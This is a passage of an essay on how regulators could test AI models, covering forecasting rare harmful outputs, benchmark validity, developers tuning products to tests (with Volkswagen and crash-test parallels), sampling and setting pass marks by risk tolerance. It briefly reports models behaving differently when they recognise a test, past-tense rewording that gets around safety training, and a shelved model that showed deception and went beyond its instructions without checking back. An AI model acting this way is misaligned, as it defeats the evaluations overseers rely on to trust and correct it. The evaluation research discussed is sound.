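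Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the prompts they test. They estimate how likely each of, say, 1,000 prompts is to produce a harmful answer, and plot the ten riskiest on a scale where the points should fall near a straight line. They then extend the line to forecast how risky the worst prompt among 100,000 would be. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's models.

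When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of forecasts for the single riskiest prompt, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been far larger. For most of these tests, they measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any useful answer.

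A forecast within a factor of ten is valuable to a developer deciding which hazard to work on next, but it is a weak basis for approving a model whose forecast lies just below the limit. A regulator could require a wide margin, but would have to set it using forecast errors measured on failures common enough for ordinary sampling to detect. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a statistical model accurate for moderately rare failures will also be accurate for extremely rare ones.

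Jones and colleagues also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the tester, and they note that attackers may adapt. Angell and colleagues successfully forecast the risk of "unseen" questions, but they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so most of the unseen questions were variants of ones already tested.

OpenAI avoids some of this difficulty by starting from real use. Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay past conversations up to a certain point, let the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. The developer can then compare this forecast with what happens after release. For GPT-5.4, they correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment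 Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of about ten. Williams and colleagues used roughly 1.3 million conversations, so by the rule of three, a type of failure that appeared in none of them could still occur about twice in every million.

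## When a test result does not hold in use

A test's error rates describe the models and conditions they were measured on. A regulator who uses those rates to judge a new model can go wrong if the test measures something other than the requirement, if the new model or its users differ from the earlier ones, or if the developer has tuned the model to the test. The published error rates can be low in all three cases, so the regulator has to look for these problems in other ways.

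### When the test measures something else

Suppose a regulator wants to stop chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice, and tests them with multiple-choice questions about which advice is dangerous. A chatbot could answer every question correctly and still give dangerous advice in a long conversation with a worried patient. If the regulator also used multiple-choice exams to decide which models count as compliant, the test's measured error rates will be low even though it misses this failure.

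Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 percent of the papers presenting these benchmarks offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7 percent used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Most papers defined the quality being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and safety benchmarks often relied on disputed ideas such as "harmlessness".

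These percentages are rough, because two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately often, and the papers date from 2018 to 2024. Still, a regulator looking for a ready-made test would find many tests like these. Some benchmarks, for example, reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a high score does not predict how well a model will do with numbers that are harder to work with.

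The answer key can also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a well-known collection of very hard academic questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of its physics questions found 16 whose answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. A model loses marks for answering those questions correctly. Even with a perfect key, the exam would suit few requirements, since 41 percent of it is mathematics. The Conversation's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) points out that the score is almost useless to someone choosing a model for customer service.

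A tester can check whether a test measures something unintended by changing a detail that should not affect the score. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a specific format. If a model's score jumps when the tester relaxes that requirement, the test was partly measuring the model's ability to follow the format.

A stronger check compares test results with what happens later, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, has done. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the outer quarter of its front. Researchers then matched the ratings with police reports of frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars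 rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, after adjustments for differences between the cars and the drivers. The reduction was 11 percent for cars rated acceptable and 5 percent for cars rated marginal.

The ratings therefore predict deaths, although the difference between good and acceptable seems to matter little. The federal databases do not identify the kind of crash the test imitates, so the researchers had to include all frontal crashes. The test's value is probably greater for the crashes it imitates than for frontal crashes overall.

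### When the new model or its users differ

A test validated on some models may not work on others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models retrained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. A regulator who had validated the benchmarks on ordinary models would not have detected the increase in errors from the scores.

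Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's test results before release and its behaviour in use the "evaluation gap". They cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

The mix of users can also change the result. Safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that was uncommon in the training data. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1 percent of risky requests in English and 2 percent of those in Swahili. If 5 percent of the risky requests in the test are in Swahili and the rest are in English, its overall failure rate is about 0.2 percent. If the Swahili share rises to 30 percent after release, the rate is nearly 0.7 percent, although the model is the same and the grader made no mistakes. Separate results for each language would have shown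 the higher failure rate in Swahili before release.

A score for single answers can also hide how often users will see a model fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. All five gave at least one right answer in every family, so they were able to answer each kind of question but did not do so reliably.

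Much of this drop occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of answers. If a model gets each answer right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right 88.5 percent of the time and twenty in a row right only 54 percent of the time. A rule that requires 97 percent accuracy may therefore allow an agent that works in twenty steps to fail almost half its jobs.

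*Humanity's First Exam* doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five existing models had got wrong in four tries, and chose failures that would look absurd. This selection probably also biases comparisons with other models against those five. A new model may have different weaknesses, which a test built from older models' mistakes could miss.

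### When the developer tunes the product to the test

Volkswagen installed engine software that detected when a car's emissions were being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. About 590,000 of the cars were in the United States, and there were around eleven million worldwide, according to Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue*.

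The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel car emissions on the road. For the resulting report, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, researchers drove three cars with portable instruments on board. Two of the cars met the limit in a California regulator's laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural routes.

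A laboratory result can mislead even without a defeat device, because a maker can design an engine for the speeds and temperatures of the laboratory cycle. In a white paper on European diesel cars built to the Euro 6 standard, ICCT found that only 10 percent of its road measurements were within the laboratory limit, and 13 percent were at least ten times the limit. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that when the scandal broke, Volkswagen was the only maker accused of using illegal software to produce such a gap.

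Crash tests provide a more innocent example. Until 2016 IIHS rated cars for small overlap crashes only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver. It then ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had been rated good on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) lists one result as good, three as acceptable, two as marginal and one as poor. In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded up to 13 inches further than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

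Manufacturers had strengthened the side that IIHS tested, and IIHS had encouraged them to start there. Some of the cars looked the same on both sides under the bumper covers, but the two sides performed differently, so an inspector could not have found the weakness by looking. As a check, engineers ran an older test, in which 40 percent of the front hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs. They found little difference between the sides, even in the RAV4. Manufacturers sell these cars worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the older test on the other side, so manufacturers had a reason to protect both.

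An AI developer can tune a model to a test by training it on similar questions, or by building many versions and submitting the one that scores best. Bengio and colleagues report that models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. As with the cars, the sign to look for is a large gap between results on the official test and on a slightly different one.

### Does a valid test need a causal theory?

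Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators cannot fix these problems with better benchmarks. They say a crash test is useful only because a theory links it to crashes that nobody has tested. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should withstand a slower one, in which the force is smaller. Similarly, researchers who have a theory that a drug's effect depends on body weight know to test patients of different weights, and can apply the results to later patients of similar weight.

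Deep learning, the method behind all the leading AI models, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers to pick up any pattern in the data that helps, and nobody can reliably say which patterns a finished model uses. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, three dangerous and three safe. The toy refuses the three dangerous ones, but only because they all contain the word "help". It would answer "provide instructions for building a bomb", which doesn't contain that word. Real models have learned equally crude shortcuts; one tended to answer "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a". Stanovsky and colleagues argue that if a regulator doesn't know which features a model relies on, no benchmark of any size can show how it will respond to the next request.

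They do not demand a perfect theory, and they accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. But they argue that scientists at least have a theory to revise when a drug or a car causes harm. For high-risk uses of AI, they would rely on human oversight instead of test results.

This is a powerful objection to any test with made-up questions, but the comparison with cars is weaker than it looks. Newton's laws apply to both sides of a Toyota, yet IIHS had to crash the car to find out how badly the passenger's side would do. Its evidence that good ratings go with fewer deaths also came from counting deaths rather than from mechanics.

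Medicine is a harder case for Stanovsky and colleagues. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, but researchers still disagree about how it works. Regulators can approve such a drug because trials show that patients who take it do better than those who do not.

Most drug trials recruit volunteers, rather than drawing patients at random from everyone who might take the drug, and then decide at random who gets it. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain why the results apply to later patients, although people often think it does. The random assignment shows that the drug caused the difference among the volunteers. To apply the result to later patients, a regulator has to assume that their bodies are similar enough to the volunteers', and biology gives some support for this. Stanovsky and colleagues have a point here, because nobody has comparable grounds for assuming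 that one AI model will behave like another.

A regulator who tests the same model that will go on sale doesn't need that assumption, though. Every copy of the model is the same, and only the requests people send it vary. If the regulator draws test requests at random from real use, as Nessler and colleagues recommend, statistics alone links the test to later use. Suppose that 1 in 100 of children's requests to the toy would get past its crude rule about "help". A random sample of 299 requests would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time, even if the regulator didn't know the rule existed. If the sample contains none, such requests are probably rare in use.

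Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They warn that when developers keep changing a model until it passes, it comes to fit the quirks of the benchmark, and that this has happened even with hidden questions. A fresh sample for each attempt removes most of that problem, but an agent that breaches the rule too often can still pass by luck. The robots.txt test allows two breaches in 1,000 tasks, so an agent that breaches the rule in 0.5 percent of tasks has a 12 percent chance of passing. If its developer can submit ten equally bad versions, each for a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 73 percent. The regulator has to limit the number of attempts or use a stricter test for each. With 5,000 tasks and ten breaches allowed, such an agent would have less than a 1 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

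### What a random sample would have to look like

Few existing tests come close to this. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 percent of benchmarks used some random sampling and 7.0 percent used only random sampling. Even those benchmarks may have sampled from a convenient collection of texts rather than from real use.

For the browsing agent, the regulator would first have to define the population, for instance all tasks that users in its country gave to such agents during the past three months. It would then need access to records of those tasks, with personal details removed. It should choose users at random and take one task from each, because a single company might send thousands of nearly identical tasks that together provide little more evidence than one. The regulator could include extra tasks of serious but uncommon kinds, as long as it gives them less weight when it calculates the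 overall failure rate.

The sample has to be newer than the agent's training data, and it needs an expiry date because people will find new uses for the agent. A new kind of product has no records of use to sample. A regulator could first approve it for a small group of users and sample their use, but this exposes that group to the risk.

Records of how an older model was used also cannot fully represent the use of a new one. People will give a more capable agent harder jobs, and an agent that takes a different first step will reach websites that its predecessor never visited. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations has this limit too, which is a reason to compare its forecasts with what happens after each release.

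Nessler and colleagues concede that sampling does not work against people who are trying to cause harm. Anyone who finds a wording that works can repeat it and share it. Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get around a model's safety training. The objection by Stanovsky and colleagues therefore still mostly holds for deliberate misuse, and a regulator has to rely on experts who search for weaknesses.

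### Secret questions and public methods

Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to train a model on them. Kelly and colleagues released only about 20 percent of theirs. But when a regulator tests a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer receives every question. To keep the questions in later tests secret, the regulator has to run the model elsewhere or use new questions each time.

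Keeping test questions secret also makes bad ones harder to find. Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's centre for AI standards and now runs Axiomatic AI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. The wrong answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* support his case, since outside researchers could find them only by reading the questions. A developer facing a penalty also has a fair claim to know what the test requires, as the carmakers had in *Chrysler*.

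A regulator can largely meet both demands by publishing the sampling method, the grading rules and some examples, while keeping the current questions secret until it has used them. It can then publish the questions too, so that anyone can challenge the grading. This costs money because each round needs new questions.

### Varying the test instead of repeating it

In Salvador's scheme, the regulator repeats a sample of the developer's experiments. This would catch invented results and honest mistakes, but it would not have caught Volkswagen. California's laboratory ran the standard test on two of the cars in the road study, and both passed. According to Yacobucci, neither manufacturers' required follow-up tests nor the EPA's checks of only a few dozen vehicles a year revealed a problem. European governments, which did more of the testing before sale, also missed it.

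A test exposed the software because it was run under conditions the software did not recognise as a test. The EPA drew this lesson and, within a week of its first public notice to Volkswagen, announced that it would add screening for such devices. An AI regulator could likewise move the robots.txt tasks to unfamiliar websites or reword the instructions, without telling the developer how. For the test to be fair, the requirement has to state in advance the range of conditions it covers. It may also need a looser limit for less controlled tests. Europe's first road limit for diesel cars, for example, was 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

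Evaluators inside a company can look for tuning directly. They can check whether test questions entered the training data, how many versions the developer tried, and whether it released the version it tested. According to Volkswagen, a group in its engine division decided to modify the software, and the company's auditors later found that its testing and certification procedures were unsuited to preventing this. Someone who could read the code might have found the modification without the road tests that outsiders needed.

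According to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. But evaluators working inside a company see only what it lets them see, and they may hesitate to anger the people who grant them access. They also can't observe how the public will use a model before its release. After its emissions scandal, Volkswagen adopted both outside evaluation of its emissions tests and random tests on the road.

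### Correcting the error rates after release

When an approved model turns out to break a requirement, the regulator has found a false pass and can use it to correct the test's estimated error rates. Suppose a test fails 12 models and passes 40, and 3 of the 40 prove non-compliant within a year. Even if all 12 failures were correct, the test caught only 12 of the 15 models known to be non-compliant, so its specificity on these models was at most 80 percent. It may be much lower, because other false passes may be undiscovered. If the test's developer had advertised a specificity of 95 percent, the regulator should stop relying on that figure, because a test that specific would pass three or more of 15 non-compliant models less than 4 percent of the time.

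This works only if somebody collects the reports. Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how well current safety practices work. A report would have to identify which requirement was broken and by which version of the model, since the developer may have changed the model after approval. The regulator also needs to know how much people use each model, because ten incidents in a million conversations is a thousand times the rate of ten in a billion. IIHS could link its ratings to deaths only because it knew how many crashes each kind of car had been in.

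### Retiring worn-out tests

When IIHS began its older frontal test, it rated most cars poor or marginal. Every car now earns a good rating in the original version of that test, according to IIHS's *About our tests*, so the test no longer distinguishes between cars. AI benchmarks also stop distinguishing between systems as scores rise, usually much faster.

Around 2012, IIHS found that small overlap crashes accounted for about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the older test. It introduced the small overlap test in response. After the results for the seven SUVs, it added a version for the passenger's side, and from the 2018 model year cars had to pass this version to win its highest award, as Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports. By 2023, nearly every car it tested earned a good rating on both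 sides.

A test can also become outdated when the conditions it simulates change. IIHS's original side test used a 3,300-pound barrier moving at 31 miles an hour, but the vehicles that hit other cars have since become heavier. The new barrier weighs 4,200 pounds and moves at 37 miles an hour, which gives it about 80 percent more energy. In IIHS's *Small car performance is a mixed bag in new side crash test*, all 11 cars had good ratings in the old test, but their results in the new one varied widely.

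A test that every product passes may still be worth keeping as a minimum, because without it manufacturers could save money by removing the protection it required. For AI, the regulator first has to find out why every model passes, which it can do by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the scores. If models do equally well on both sets, they have probably improved, and the regulator can keep the requirement and add a harder one. If they do much worse on the new set, the old questions have leaked or developers have tuned their models to them, and the regulator should replace the questions and retest the models it approved using the old ones.

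## Setting the pass mark according to risk tolerance

On almost any test, including the robots.txt test, a stricter pass mark reduces false passes but fails more compliant models. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Salvador would let the required sensitivity and specificity vary with risk tolerance, but he gives no method for turning a tolerance into a number, although statisticians have had one for decades.

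### The expected loss

The method is to give each error a cost and choose the pass mark with the lowest expected loss, which is the average cost of errors per model tested:

expected loss = (share of non-compliant models × false pass rate × cost of a false pass) + (share of compliant models × false fail rate × cost of a false fail)

The harm from a false pass is what an average non-compliant model does after approval. The harm from a false fail includes the developer's lost income and whatever the public loses by getting the model late or not at all. Any common unit will do for measuring the two harms, because only their ratio affects where the best pass mark lies.

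To find that mark, consider a model whose score falls exactly on it, and call the chance that this model is non-compliant *q*. Passing it has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a false pass. Failing it has an expected cost of 1 − *q* times the cost of a false fail. If passing is cheaper, the regulator should loosen the mark to let such models through, and if failing is cheaper, it should tighten the mark. At the best mark the two are equal, so

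*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) = cost of a false fail ÷ cost of a false pass

A regulator who considers a false pass 100 times as bad as a false fail should pass a model only if the odds that it is non-compliant, given its score, are at most 1 to 100.

Kaur applies the same rule to a test that finds no failures. Suppose the regulator initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean result then has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe to 1 to 100. That takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, and 92,097 if it does so for 1 in 10,000. If the regulator initially believes that 90 percent of models are safe, the 915 prompts fall to 478.

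### One test with four pass marks

Suppose a test gives each model a hazard score, and a model passes if it scores below the mark, *t*. Scores are normally distributed around 0 for compliant models and around 2 for non-compliant ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Suppose also that 90 percent of the models submitted are compliant, so the odds of non-compliance before the test are 1 to 9.

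With these curves, a non-compliant model is e<sup>2*t* − 2</sup> times as likely as a compliant one to score exactly *t*. Multiplying this by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. If *R* is the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail, the best mark satisfies

(1 ÷ 9) × e<sup>2*t* − 2</sup> = 1 ÷ *R*

which gives

*t* = 1 + ½ ln(9 ÷ *R*)

| A false pass costs | Best pass mark | Sensitivity | Specificity |
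|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a false fail | 2.10 | 98% | 46% |
| 10 times as much | 0.95 | 83% | 85% |
| 100 times as much | −0.20 | 42% | 99% |
| 1,000 times as much | −1.36 | 9% | over 99.9% |

If a false pass and a false fail are equally bad, the best pass mark passes more than half of the non-compliant models, because only 10 models in every 100 are non-compliant and a stricter mark would wrongly fail too many of the other 90. If a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false fail, the best mark fails most of the compliant models. All four rows describe the same test, so anyone who reports a sensitivity and specificity for a test of this kind should also state the pass mark.

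No pass mark on this test reaches 95 percent on both measures. The closest is a mark of 1, halfway between the two curves, where both measures are 84 percent. To reach 95 percent on both, the two groups' averages would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations apart. About 2.7 times as many trials would achieve this if all the spread in the scores came from sampling, but more trials can't remove real differences among the models in each group.

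Even on that better test, a pass mark that gives 95 percent sensitivity and specificity would be the wrong choice if a false pass were 100 times as harmful as a false fail. Counting each false fail as a loss of 1, the expected loss would be about 55 per 100 models. The best pass mark, with 82 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, would reduce it to about 25. A rule that requires both error rates to be the same can therefore force a regulator to choose a worse pass mark, even with a good test.

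### What a pass is worth

A regulator also needs to know how many of the models it approves are likely to be non-compliant, which depends on the share of applicants that comply as well as on the test's error rates. A test with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 80 percent passes 95 percent of compliant models and 20 percent of non-compliant ones. If 900 of 1,000 applicants comply, the test passes 855 compliant models and 20 non-compliant ones, so 2.3 percent of the passing models are non-compliant. If only 500 comply, it passes 475 compliant models and 100 non-compliant ones, and the non-compliant share rises to 17 percent.

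| Share of applicants that comply (the base rate) | Passing models that are non-compliant | Failing models that are compliant |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% | 86% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 50% | 17% | 6% |
| 20% | 46% | 2% |

In the top row, a developer whose model fails can reasonably reply that the test is probably wrong, so a regulator should follow each failure with a second, independent test. In the bottom row, a fail is nearly always correct but a pass is correct barely more than half the time, so the regulator should retest the models that pass.

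The base rate also depends on how developers respond to the rule. If they test their own models first and fix the problems they find, more of the models they submit will comply. If the pass mark is lenient and applying is cheap, some will submit models they have doubts about, and a pass will be weaker evidence of compliance than the regulator calculated.

### Drug trials and the severity of the disease

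Companies conventionally design drug trials so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the false approval rate that would minimise expected loss for different diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, the best rate was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, stricter than the convention.

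A 2015 working paper with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo, explains where such figures come from. They scored the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability among people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They used that score as the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works. Approving a drug that doesn't work harms patients through its side effects, and they set that harm at 0.07 for every drug. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works is therefore about ten times as harmful as approving one that doesn't, but for prostate cancer it is somewhat less harmful.

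Montazerhodjat and Lo used the same method to choose the size of the trial. A larger trial leads to fewer errors, but it delays an effective drug for patients outside the trial and gives an ineffective one to more volunteers. The best trial would have 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. Across 25 deadly diseases, the best false approval rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.9 percent. The chance of approving an effective drug stayed above 98 percent for all but one disease, because the trials were large and wrongly rejecting a drug would harm so many people.

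These results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of drugs entering such trials that work, which Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed to be half. If 60 percent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best false approval rate would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. If the trial stayed the same size, the rate would rise only to about 33 percent under their formula. The rest of the increase comes from making the trial smaller, since a regulator who already expects a drug to work has less reason to wait for evidence.

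A false approval rate of 28 percent for pancreatic cancer drugs is probably too lenient. Some cancer drugs are far more toxic than a harm value of 0.07 implies, and such a lenient standard would lead companies to test drugs they had little faith in, which would lower the share of tested drugs that work. The direction of the result is much more certain than the figures. A regulator that applies one false approval rate to every disease treats a mistake about a mild illness as if it mattered as much as a mistake about a fatal one.

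The convention has nevertheless lasted. The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with prior estimates, as this method requires. A statistics blog post, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), expresses some disappointment that the guidance's first design approach still calibrates the trial to its false approval rate.

### How other industries state their tolerance

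*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) looks at how regulators in other fields decide how much danger to accept. Many use a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. Here are some of the paper's examples.

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Rocket launch, United States | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch |
| Airliner, United States | One failure that prevents safe flight and landing in a billion flight hours |
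| Nuclear plant, United Kingdom | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Nuclear plant, Netherlands | 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100 |

The Dutch limit falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, so one accident that kills 100 people counts as worse than ten accidents that kill 10 each. A regulator with the same aversion to disasters would treat a false pass as worse than the average number of deaths alone would indicate.

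The launch limit shows how much engineering knowledge such a threshold needs. The American authorities used to set a limit of 0.00003 each for falling debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 0.0001, close to the old total. They could add the three dangers up because a launch company can estimate each one from how often rockets fail, where the pieces would fall and how many people live there.

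Nobody can do this calculation for an AI model. There are few past incidents to draw on and little understanding of why models fail. Koessler and colleagues also point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A rule could easily set a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per model, but two competent analysts could produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, and the rule would give no way to choose between them.

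Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before its developer must add safeguards. Evaluators can test for a capability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk. They also recommend that risk thresholds inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve.

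### From a risk threshold to a specificity

A regulator can calculate a required error rate from a risk threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that the regulator will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an approved model causes some disaster. Suppose also that a non-compliant model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing it each year and a compliant model has none. Then at most 1 percent of approved models can be non-compliant.

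If 90 percent of applicants comply and the test passes 95 percent of those, it can pass at most 8.6 percent of non-compliant models to keep them to 1 percent of all models that pass. This requires a specificity of about 91 percent. If only half of applicants comply, the required specificity rises to about 99 percent.

This calculation limits the harm from approved models but doesn't account for false fails, so a regulator could meet the limit by rejecting nearly every model. Many industries address this with two thresholds, as the British nuclear regulator does. A risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, a company must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI regulator could treat test scores similarly, failing models that score above one mark, passing those below a lower one, and requiring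 extra safeguards or evidence for those in between.

The regulator still has to decide what risk to accept, and Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied a number from somebody else. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, however, the limits vary widely. A British body accepts a yearly chance of 1 in a million when companies transport dangerous substances, while a Swiss one accepts only 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Anyone who wants to borrow a risk tolerance for AI from an established industry could therefore find precedents for a wide range of figures.

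Shipping is an exception. Its regulators estimated how much economic benefit, measured by airlines' revenue, aviation produces for each death it causes, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would be hard to use for AI, because a scientific discovery made with AI may be worth far more to the public than the developer earns from it.

### Tolerances that companies set for themselves

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets each company that signs it set its own risk tolerance. The company defines tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. This resembles what Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that no public body sets the risk threshold behind the tiers. A company could follow the procedure and still accept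 much more risk than the public would.

A company's own standard can still stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

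OpenAI's decision meant giving up a product that, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), could do more complex work with less human help. This is some evidence that companies don't always set the mark wherever their latest model falls, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's mark is in the right place. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, but an outsider can't tell how much deception OpenAI would have accepted. One refusal also can't show how often the same tests pass a deceptive model, or whether they failed GPT-6.1 Astra wrongly.

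### Who should choose the tolerance

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should choose, because the worst harms from AI would fall on people outside the company. A company that considers only its own losses will count all the harm from a false fail but only part of the harm from a false pass. Suppose a false pass harms the public 100 times as much as a false fail harms the developer, but the developer bears only a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer would then use a ratio of 10 instead of 100. In the example with four pass marks, it would choose 0.95, which passes about 15 percent of non-compliant models, while the public would want −0.20, which passes about 1 percent.

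They also want the threshold set before anyone estimates the risk of a particular model. A company with a finished model has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risk is acceptable. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this but creates a temptation to produce a low estimate. To counter that, regulators could check the estimates themselves or require companies to use outside assessors. They could also have a different assessor evaluate each step leading to a harm, so that no one person controls the total estimate.

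The opposing case is that the right pass mark depends on details a regulator doesn't know. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate this with the melanoma detector. If a hospital uses it to replace yearly check-ups by dermatologists, it should outperform the dermatologists. If family doctors use it as an extra check on patients who would otherwise see no specialist, a less accurate detector may be good enough. Even "as good as a human" could mean as good as the average dermatologist or the best one. The researchers conclude that uniform thresholds can't work across all the uses the AI Act covers, and that companies should document their reasons for the thresholds they choose.

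Both sides can be largely right, because a risk tolerance is different from a pass mark. A regulator could decide how many missed melanomas it would accept to avoid a given number of needless referrals, and apply that ratio to every detector. Each company would then work out the pass mark for its own product and patients. A missed melanoma would count equally in every hospital, but the pass mark could differ between hospitals. The regulator would check the companies' calculations and would need enough expertise to do so, which Koessler and colleagues acknowledge is a serious burden.

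For drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that a panel of patients, doctors, companies and officials should estimate the harm from each of the two errors, while the FDA alone decides on each drug. Keeping these roles separate makes it harder for any group to manipulate the result. Patients are good judges of the trade-off because the same person stands to gain from the drug and to suffer its side effects. With AI, the people who are harmed are often not the people who benefit. The victims of a cyberattack, for example, may never have used the model the attacker used. A panel drawn mainly from users and developers would probably accept too much risk, so an AI panel would also need members who represent people with nothing to gain from the model.

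Governments and companies also have to agree on what to compare a model with. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, releasing one more model adds little risk, so Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the increase in risk that a model causes. But if each company includes its competitors' models in the baseline, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. A regulator can prevent this by setting a fixed baseline, for instance the level of risk on a stated date.

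### When nobody knows the costs or the base rate

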